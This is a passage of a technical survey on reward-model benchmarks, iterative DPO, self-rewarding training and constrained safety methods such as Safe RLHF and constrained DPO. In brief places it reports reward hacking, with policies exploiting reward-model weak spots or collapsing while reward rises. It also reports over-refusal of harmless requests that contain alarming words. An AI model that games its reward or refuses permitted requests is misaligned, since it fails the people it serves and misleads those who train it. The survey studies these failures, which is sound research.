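The safety results vary even more. UltraRM scored a refusal above a dangerous answer only 18% of the time, so a policy trained with it could learn to comply with dangerous requests. For harmless requests containing alarming words, it correctly scored an answer above a refusal 94.8% of the time. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, tested as a DPO model, was right on 93% of the dangerous requests but only 41.6% of the harmless ones. ArmoRM did well on both, at 93% and 87.2%.

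DPO models work as reward models, but usually less well than models trained for the purpose. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 13 points below ArmoRM, a much smaller model, and was close to chance on the old test sets. Some DPO models did well on Chat Hard, where Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2%.

High RewardBench scores soon became less informative. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team found that 16 of the top 20 models on the leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. Above about 80, higher RewardBench scores did not reliably correspond to higher scores on newer benchmarks.

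### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, also led by Ai2, has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the correct answer highest, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users, which makes overlap with training data less likely.

The last column shows the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

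| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | spot invented facts and other basic errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | check constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | recognize the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | judge when to comply and when to refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | reject answers that stray from the question | 98.4 |
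| Ties | 102 | treat equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |

Ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 0.5 for brown would pass. If green scored only 0.6, the order would still be right, but the scores would push the policy strongly towards red for no good reason.

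Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. ArmoRM, for example, fell from about 90 to 66.5. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a reward model that is right in each of three independent comparisons 90% of the time picks the best of four answers only 73% of the time. The Skywork model in the table averages 84.1, which was still the highest score among the conventional reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026).

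### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how it will perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers written by the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. The quality of the picks across seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

With PPO, by contrast, extra reward model accuracy helped little beyond a modest level, though a very poor reward model did hurt. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same SFT model, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to roughly the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data.

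Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results when used to train a policy with PPO. These reward models had been trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model. Both were built on the same Llama 3.1 base model, so a reward model can be a poor match for a policy even when they share a base. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise groups to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from their own SFT model, instead of downloading the top model itself.

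Ivison and colleagues had seen a similar gap with Tülu 2. They varied the reward model's size and its training data, using either UltraFeedback alone or a mix of six datasets, then trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy with each reward model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
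| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

With the 13-billion-parameter reward models, the mix raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points, yet the policy scored 0.6 points lower. That drop is small enough to be chance, so the mix probably did no real harm, but the policy certainly didn't improve in proportion to the reward model's score. The larger UltraFeedback model helped mainly with school mathematics.

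*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had people judge policies trained on reward models' labels. The UC Berkeley team sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They labelled these answers with each of nine popular reward models and trained one policy with DPO on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes between the resulting policies and three unmodified Llama models.

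Among these top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model led RewardBench at about that time, but the policy trained with it had an Arena score of 1173, no better than the original model's 1178. Overlap with the test prompts may have inflated Skywork's RewardBench score. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B reached 1216, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes against the original model. Frick was also the lead author of the Athene models, but the voting was blind, so favouritism is unlikely.

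The team's own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human votes with 2,555 prompts whose answers software can check. Its best measures had a correlation of about 0.77 with the Arena results. Accuracy on the human votes was the most useful measure. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. However, the comparison covered only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that range does not allow for the choice among many measures. The policies were also all trained from one base model with offline DPO, so the result may not hold for PPO.

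### What makes a reward model a good teacher

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is the best possible one. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are. It strengthens answers that score above expectation, and if all the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, it has little to work with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance:

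$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled independently from the policy $\pi$. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer, however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

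Princeton researchers tested how a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores affect training, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. One artificial reward model ranked all answers perfectly but gave them similar scores. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The deliberately extreme reward model affects these figures, and accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving earlier or got worse.

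Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When the team trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, different policies did best with different reward models, so a single leaderboard cannot rank reward models correctly for every policy.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) continued this work and found that some reward errors do no harm. A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect. A score that is too low can even help if the answer is mediocre but common. In a simple simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy moved to the mediocre answer and stayed there a long time because it produced that answer far more often than the best one. When the researchers changed the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the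 best answer.

They used this to design a better accuracy measure, which ignores a ranking error if the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward. They tested it with 13 reward models and four small policies, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. It usually predicted the training result better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that result stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

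A reward model can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. Generative reward models write an explanation before they choose, so researchers can check for this. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had a faulty explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a reward model may prefer a comforting reply because it uses bullet points, and a policy can then learn to add bullet points without becoming any kinder. The comparison covers only two reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the two models' explanations against them.

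A group with several candidate reward models should test them on answers from its own policy and check both the ranking and the spread of the scores. A short training run with each of the best two or three is still the most reliable test.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that if one model scores an answer too highly, the others will not. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and answer B scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 1.0. B has the higher average, at 2.0 to 1.9, because one model scored it very highly. If we compare the lowest scores instead, A wins by 1.8 to 1.0. Using the lowest score guards better against over-optimization, but it may also reject a good answer that one model underrates.

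Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) that ensembles reduce overoptimization. Razin and colleagues suggest another benefit, which they did not test. If one reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's answers, another may still give them clearly different scores. The gain in accuracy can be small. In Frick and colleagues' tests, a combination of LLM judges agreed with 68.6% of human votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge.

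An ensemble of reward models helps only when the models make different mistakes. If all of them learned from data in which longer answers usually won, even taking the lowest of their scores will favour longer answers. Many leading open reward models share a base model or training data, so a research group that combines several of them may get less protection than it expects. The group must also run every model on every answer.

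### What outsiders cannot check about private reward models

Lambert and colleagues put scores for some companies' private reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard but left them out of the paper because nobody else could reproduce them. Outsiders cannot inspect these models' training data for errors or overlap with test prompts, and the amount of hidden data can be large. For Llama 2, Meta added 1.4 million preference pairs of its own to about 1.5 million public ones.

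A benchmark score also doesn't measure how well a reward model suits the policy it trains. To measure that, researchers would need samples from a company's policy at the stage when the reward model was in use, and companies rarely release those intermediate versions. Researchers therefore couldn't tell how well a private reward model works in training from access to the reward model alone.

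## Generating new preference pairs during training

A fixed preference dataset becomes less relevant during DPO because the policy begins to generate answers unlike those in the data. Iterative DPO therefore creates new pairs in each round. The policy generates several answers to every prompt, a judge ranks them, and the developer forms pairs from the ranking for DPO training. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next round. Online DPO runs the same loop in much smaller steps, with new answers for every batch.

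Like PPO, the loop trains the policy on its own current answers. It keeps DPO's loss and needs no value model, but it again requires generating and judging answers during training, which DPO had made unnecessary. Anthropic and Meta had already trained in rounds with paid labellers. Most outside groups can't afford fresh human labels, so they use a model as the judge.

### Choices in each round

In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues published a detailed recipe with code, data and models. The team, from Salesforce AI Research and the University of Illinois, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B base model and then ran three training rounds with 20,000 prompts each. The policy generated 16 answers per prompt, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 for variety. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair.

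Sampling more answers widens the gap between the best and worst scores, with diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two answers, 2.3 with five and 3.5 with 16. A wide gap makes the label more reliable, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest that clearly different answers cause less likelihood displacement. But with more samples, the top answer is also more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

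The developer must also decide whether to renew the reference model. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, while other teams switch to the previous round's policy. If the reward $r$ stays the same, the ideal policy after $T$ rounds with a renewed reference is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore allow as much drift as one round at $\beta = 0.033$. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy stays the same however many rounds the developer runs.

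Dong and colleagues started each round from the latest policy instead of going back to the SFT model. This halved the training time, and they saw no loss of quality.

### Who judges the answers

Dong and colleagues used a reward model they had trained on a broad mix of open preference data. The table compares their three models and shows the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
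|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6% | 74.2% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4% | 79.8% |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1% | 80.7% |

Iterative DPO scored about nine points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and seven higher on Arena-Hard, but only one higher on school mathematics. The result depended heavily on the reward model. When the team used UltraRM instead, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 20.7%, lower than with offline DPO. The better reward model was built from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, so the method relied indirectly on some of Meta's work.

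Another version of the model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 44.8%, but its results on academic benchmarks dropped significantly. The team chose the final model partly by having people look at its answers to random prompts.

A policy can also judge its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 scoring examples checked against human rankings. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless they were tied. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

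The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before DPO to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became slightly better at judging responses, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement in judging came earlier, from training on scoring examples, since a model without them agreed with people only 65.1% of the time. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered even more. With a different five-point scale, the agreement of the model without scoring examples fell to 26.6%.

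Yuan and colleagues' loop relied on two other models, a separate Llama 2 chat model to write the new prompts and Anthropic's Claude 2 to help choose when to stop training. The trained model improved little in mathematics and reasoning, and its scores on four of five standard benchmarks fell somewhat between the start and end of DPO. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

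Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no judge. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took prompts and answers from an SFT dataset and always preferred the dataset's answer to the policy's. After each round, the new policy becomes both the reference model and the source of the next losing answers. The authors were all at UCLA, but they depended on companies for the model and the data. They started from Hugging Face's SFT version of Zephyr and used 50,000 UltraChat prompts. They describe the winning answers as human, but OpenAI's models had generated UltraChat.

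SPIN raised the average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. In the second round, it passed a DPO model trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78, still below the 7.34 that Tunstall and colleagues reported for Zephyr after DPO, though the scores may not be strictly comparable. SPIN is attractive for a group that has good example answers but no preference labels. NVIDIA included it in the training toolkit that *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes.

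Shangmin Guo and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced online AI feedback (OAIF) in 2024. It uses a separate language model as the judge at every training step. The current policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the policy learns from the pair with the loss from DPO, IPO or SLiC, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) reports that the judge is typically a stronger model than the policy.

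A choice between two answers does not record how much better one is. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore asked the judge for scores, which *Direct Advantage Regression* uses as weights in supervised fine-tuning. The scores matched human judgements more often than the judge's direct choices did, and the resulting models outperformed those trained with OAIF.

### Why fresh answers help

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment at Google DeepMind that ruled out the possibility that fresh answers help only because a new judge adds information. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judge and labelled four public preference datasets. The offline policy learned directly from these labels. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels and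 then judged fresh answers. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policy generally had a higher win rate than the offline one, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, so uneven tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

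They then looked for the cause. One possible cause was that online training covers more kinds of answers. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This brought little improvement on three of the four datasets and came close to online training only on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that answers can be slightly out of date. This is encouraging for training in rounds, where the policy changes between batches of samples.

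Training on better answers did not close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policy, whose answers were much better than the originals, but the offline policy trained on them was only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs generated by a model close to the starting policy worked better. A group that can generate answers only once should therefore consider sampling from its own SFT model, even if a stronger model is available. The experiment used small, older models and a simulated judge, and it did not give both methods equal computing time.

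How much fresh answers help depends on the task. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using toy problems and data from AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. The team came from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Google DeepMind and UW–Madison, and included four of DPO's authors. Fresh samples helped most when the reference model rarely wrote the best answers. For example, if people want very short answers and the SFT model usually writes long ones, the first round makes shorter answers more common, so the next round's samples include some that are shorter still. If the SFT model already writes good answers often, offline training can be enough.

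Comparisons by Lanchantin, Swamy and their colleagues also favoured newly generated answers. The main counterexample is Xu and colleagues' work on code, where iterative DPO scored below SFT.

### How repeated rounds go wrong

Answers tend to get longer with every round. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. Even a small bias toward longer answers in the judge can have a large effect. Dong and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of only 0.06 between score and length, yet their final policy wrote much longer answers than the SFT model.

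When choosing pairs, they tried subtracting one point of reward per 1,000 characters in an answer. The average answer length on Arena-Hard prompts fell from 656 to 382. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, while the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. Arena-Hard did not correct for length in this test, so part of the policy's earlier lead there probably came from long answers.

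Gains also shrink. SPIN added 2.7 points to the benchmark average in its first round, 1.3 in its second and about 1.0 in the last two together. Chen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, each round gives

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_t$ is the policy after round $t$, $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers, and $\lambda$ has the role of $\beta$. If an answer is four times as probable in the data as under the policy, a round with $\lambda = 2$ doubles its probability before rescaling. Once the two distributions match, the ratio is 1 and the policy stops changing. SPIN therefore cannot make the policy's answers better than those in the dataset.

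When the judge is a learned model, its accuracy is the limiting factor. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. A self-rewarding model can reinforce its own mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the score is the log-probability the policy gives its own answer. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If there are two possible answers, one with a probability of 60% rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two, whether or not it is correct.

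Meta-Rewarding, a later extension of Yuan and colleagues' method, trains the judge as well. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model evaluates its own judgements, and DPO on those evaluations improves its judging. The method also includes a correction for length bias. Training the judge may keep it from falling behind the policy, but the model still produces all the new labels.

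Wrong labels can also build up when each round updates the reference model. The table shows how this depended on the share of flipped labels in Fu and Xue's experiment. The figures are a 3-billion-parameter model's win rates against its SFT version, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
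| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

When 10% of labels were flipped, the small drop in the third round could be chance, since the test had about 1,000 prompts. But the win rate fell further on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Random flips are also a milder test than a consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers.

### What three rounds cost

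Suppose a group runs three rounds with 20,000 prompts per round and five answers per prompt. The policy has to write 300,000 answers, which yield at most 60,000 best-against-worst pairs. The number of judgements depends on the judge:

| Way of judging | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Reward model scores each answer once | 300,000 |
| LLM judge finds the best and worst by comparison | up to 360,000 |
| LLM judge compares every possible pair | 600,000 |
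| Policy scores each answer three times | 900,000 |

If answers average 400 tokens, the policy generates 120 million tokens. At an assumed 2,500 tokens per second on one GPU, that takes about 13 GPU-hours for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two epochs of DPO on 60,000 pairs would take roughly 20 to 40 GPU-hours, scaled from Zephyr's training time, and scoring with a reward model would add a few more. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total is under $200, excluding failed runs and tuning.

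An LLM judge behind a paid service costs much more. At AlpacaFarm's price of $6 per thousand labels, 360,000 comparisons would cost about $2,200. Human labels at $300 per thousand would cost $108,000. Generating 16 answers per prompt, as Dong and colleagues did, would produce 960,000 answers, so a small group has good reason to begin with four or five per prompt.

### The method in 2026

Much of the 2026 work on iterative DPO is about reducing the resources it needs or making it more stable. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026) again finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO, and proposes a way to get some of the benefit without repeated generation and labelling. With 10% of labels flipped, Fu and Xue raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% by merging earlier policies into the reference model.

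RLVR has taken over much of this role for mathematics and code, but iterative DPO remains useful for open-ended chat, where no program can check the answers. A group with a working offline pipeline can first try one round, using answers from its own SFT model and a reward model it has tested on those answers. It should run a second round only if the length-corrected win rate rises.

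## Training for harmlessness with open safety data

All the methods so far learn from a single judgment of which of two answers is better. For some requests, that judgment has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organized, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so a labeller who can pick only one has to decide how much each quality matters.

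The label does not record how the labeller weighed helpfulness against harm. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and answer B scores 1 and −1. A labeller who subtracts a quarter of the harm score from the helpfulness score gets 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B, and picks A. Another who subtracts the full harm score gets 1 for A and 2 for B, and picks B. The two labellers agree on every score but choose different answers, and a reward model trained on their labels can only treat the contradiction as noise.

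Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give answers one overall label and also separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The workers agreed 61.7% of the time on the overall label, 69.0% on helpfulness, and 66.5% on safety.

### Two datasets with separate labels

Tests by Ivison and colleagues showed that general preference data does little for harmlessness. Researchers at Peking University built two open datasets specifically for safety, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

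| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | about 44,600 |
| Distinct question-answer pairs | 99,734 | about 265,000 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | none | 3 |
| Comparisons | 361,903 for each criterion | about 166,800 |
| Labellers | over 70 crowdworkers | 28 full-time workers, with AI help |
| Licence | CC BY-NC | CC BY-NC |

The BeaverTails team took prompts mainly from a dataset of people's attempts to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers, and had Alpaca-7B answer them. Workers first checked each question and answer against 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and marked the pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the question and answer together, so a sensible reply to an alarming question counts as safe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness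 and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers had to rank above unsafe ones.

The team often gives the dataset's size as 333,963 question-answer pairs, but that number counts labels. On average, 3.3 workers labelled each distinct pair. Workers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 82% of the time, but on the harmlessness ranking only 61% and on the helpfulness ranking 62%. The ranking figures are no higher than the agreement on a single overall label in Dai and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the prompts and answers differed, but separate labels clearly don't remove most of the disagreement.

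PKU-SafeRLHF adds three levels of severity for harm. Minor harm is short-lived, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires help from professionals or the authorities. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time. Language models wrote at least 78% of the prompts, and three fine-tuned Llama models wrote the answers. The dataset also includes single overall labels, so other researchers can compare the two kinds of labelling.

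Ji and colleagues compared training with separate labels to training with single labels on three models. Separate labels gave higher win rates against the original model. For the Llama 3 version, the harmlessness win rate was 92.5% with separate labels and 86.8% with single labels, and the helpfulness win rate was 87.8% compared with 82.5%. But the team used ordinary RLHF for the single labels and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so part of the gain may come from the algorithm.

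### How Safe RLHF works

Safe RLHF trains two models on the separate labels. The reward model learns helpfulness with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model $C$ learns harmfulness, and its loss has an extra part:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_s)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(y_s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_s$ the safer one. The sign $s$ is +1 if the workers marked an answer as unsafe and −1 if they marked it as safe. The first term trains the model to tell which answer is more harmful. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero point, so without these two terms a limit on cost would have no meaning.

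Dai and colleagues would ideally require every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that for all possible answers, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

$R$ is the reward, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. PPO then trains the policy to maximize $R - \lambda C$, minus the usual KL penalty. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty on harmful answers, and falls once the policy satisfies the limit.

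In the example above, answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1.

| Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

A wins until the multiplier reaches 0.5, and then B wins. The multiplier moves in small steps, following the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

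where $J_C$ is a running estimate of how far the average cost exceeds the limit. With $\alpha = 0.04$, a multiplier of 1 and an excess of 2, the next value is about 1.08. If the average is 2 below the limit, the next value is about 0.92. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive.

A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful answers. If A and B were the only possible answers and the limit were zero, the policy could give the harmful answer half the time, because the costs of +1 and −1 would cancel. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in their first round and tightened it to −3 afterwards.

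The method also needs more memory than ordinary PPO because it uses six models instead of four, adding the cost model and a second value model that predicts costs.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the process three times, starting from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B. In every round, the latest model wrote three to six answers per prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models before running PPO. From the second round, researchers also attacked the latest model with adversarial prompts and added the ones that worked to the prompt set. The open reproductions of RLHF had left out this kind of repeated human labelling.

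Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters placed the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. With those gaps, the final model would be expected to win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

This is a large improvement, but Alpaca-7B was an easy model to make safer. The test prompts covered the same 14 categories as the labelling guide, and some came from the same attack sessions that supplied training prompts. All of them were single questions. The 2.45% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle long conversations or new kinds of attack. Later data was also harder for the cost model, whose accuracy at telling safe from unsafe answers fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two.

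The team also tested whether the moving multiplier was necessary by training with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In a separate test, PPO on single overall labels made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

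Few university groups could repeat all of this. The labelling firm screened about 200 candidates and kept 70, and Dai and colleagues describe the costs as substantial. But they released the data and code, which later groups have reused. For example, Xu and colleagues used the Safe RLHF data to compare DPO and PPO on safety.

### Putting the limit into a DPO-style loss

The simplest way to use separate helpfulness and safety labels with DPO is to merge them into one preference. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. This rule works with the standard DPO loss, but it fixes the balance between helpfulness and safety before training begins.

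*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the multiplier but drops PPO. Its method, constrained DPO, scores every answer in the dataset with a reward model and a cost model, then draws new preference labels from a Bradley-Terry model of $R - \lambda C$. In the running example, A is chosen 55% of the time when the multiplier is 0.4, and B is chosen 73% of the time when it is 1. The developer runs DPO on the new labels, measures the average cost of the policy's answers, adjusts the multiplier and trains again.

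The Tulane University team tested this with 2,000 BeaverTails prompts and five answers to each, scored by learned models.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Plain DPO made the model more helpful and more harmful. Constrained DPO with a multiplier of 0.4 had an average cost, or harmfulness score, of −0.58, which met the limit of zero, and a much higher reward than Safe RLHF. However, the Safe RLHF model started from an older Llama model, which could explain part of the difference. Constrained DPO's costs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16.7. If they followed a bell curve, almost half the answers would still have a cost above zero. The method avoids reinforcement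 learning but still needs a reward model and a cost model, plus a full DPO run for each value of the multiplier.

SACPO trains in two steps, usually first for helpfulness and then for safety. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove that this can reach the same optimum as training for both at once. The reason is that $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, so the ideal policy for the combined score is the ideal helpful policy, reweighted for safety:

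$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_R(y\mid x)\, e^{-\lambda C(x,y)/\beta}$$

The second step is therefore ordinary DPO with the helpful policy $\pi_R$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ of 4, the second step uses 0.025. The two steps can use different prompts and different losses, such as KTO for one of them, and neither needs a reward or cost model. But the developer must choose the multiplier without knowing its ideal value, so the limit holds only if the guess is good. Wachi and colleagues reduce the computation this search takes by merging the weights of trained models in different proportions. They report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF did.

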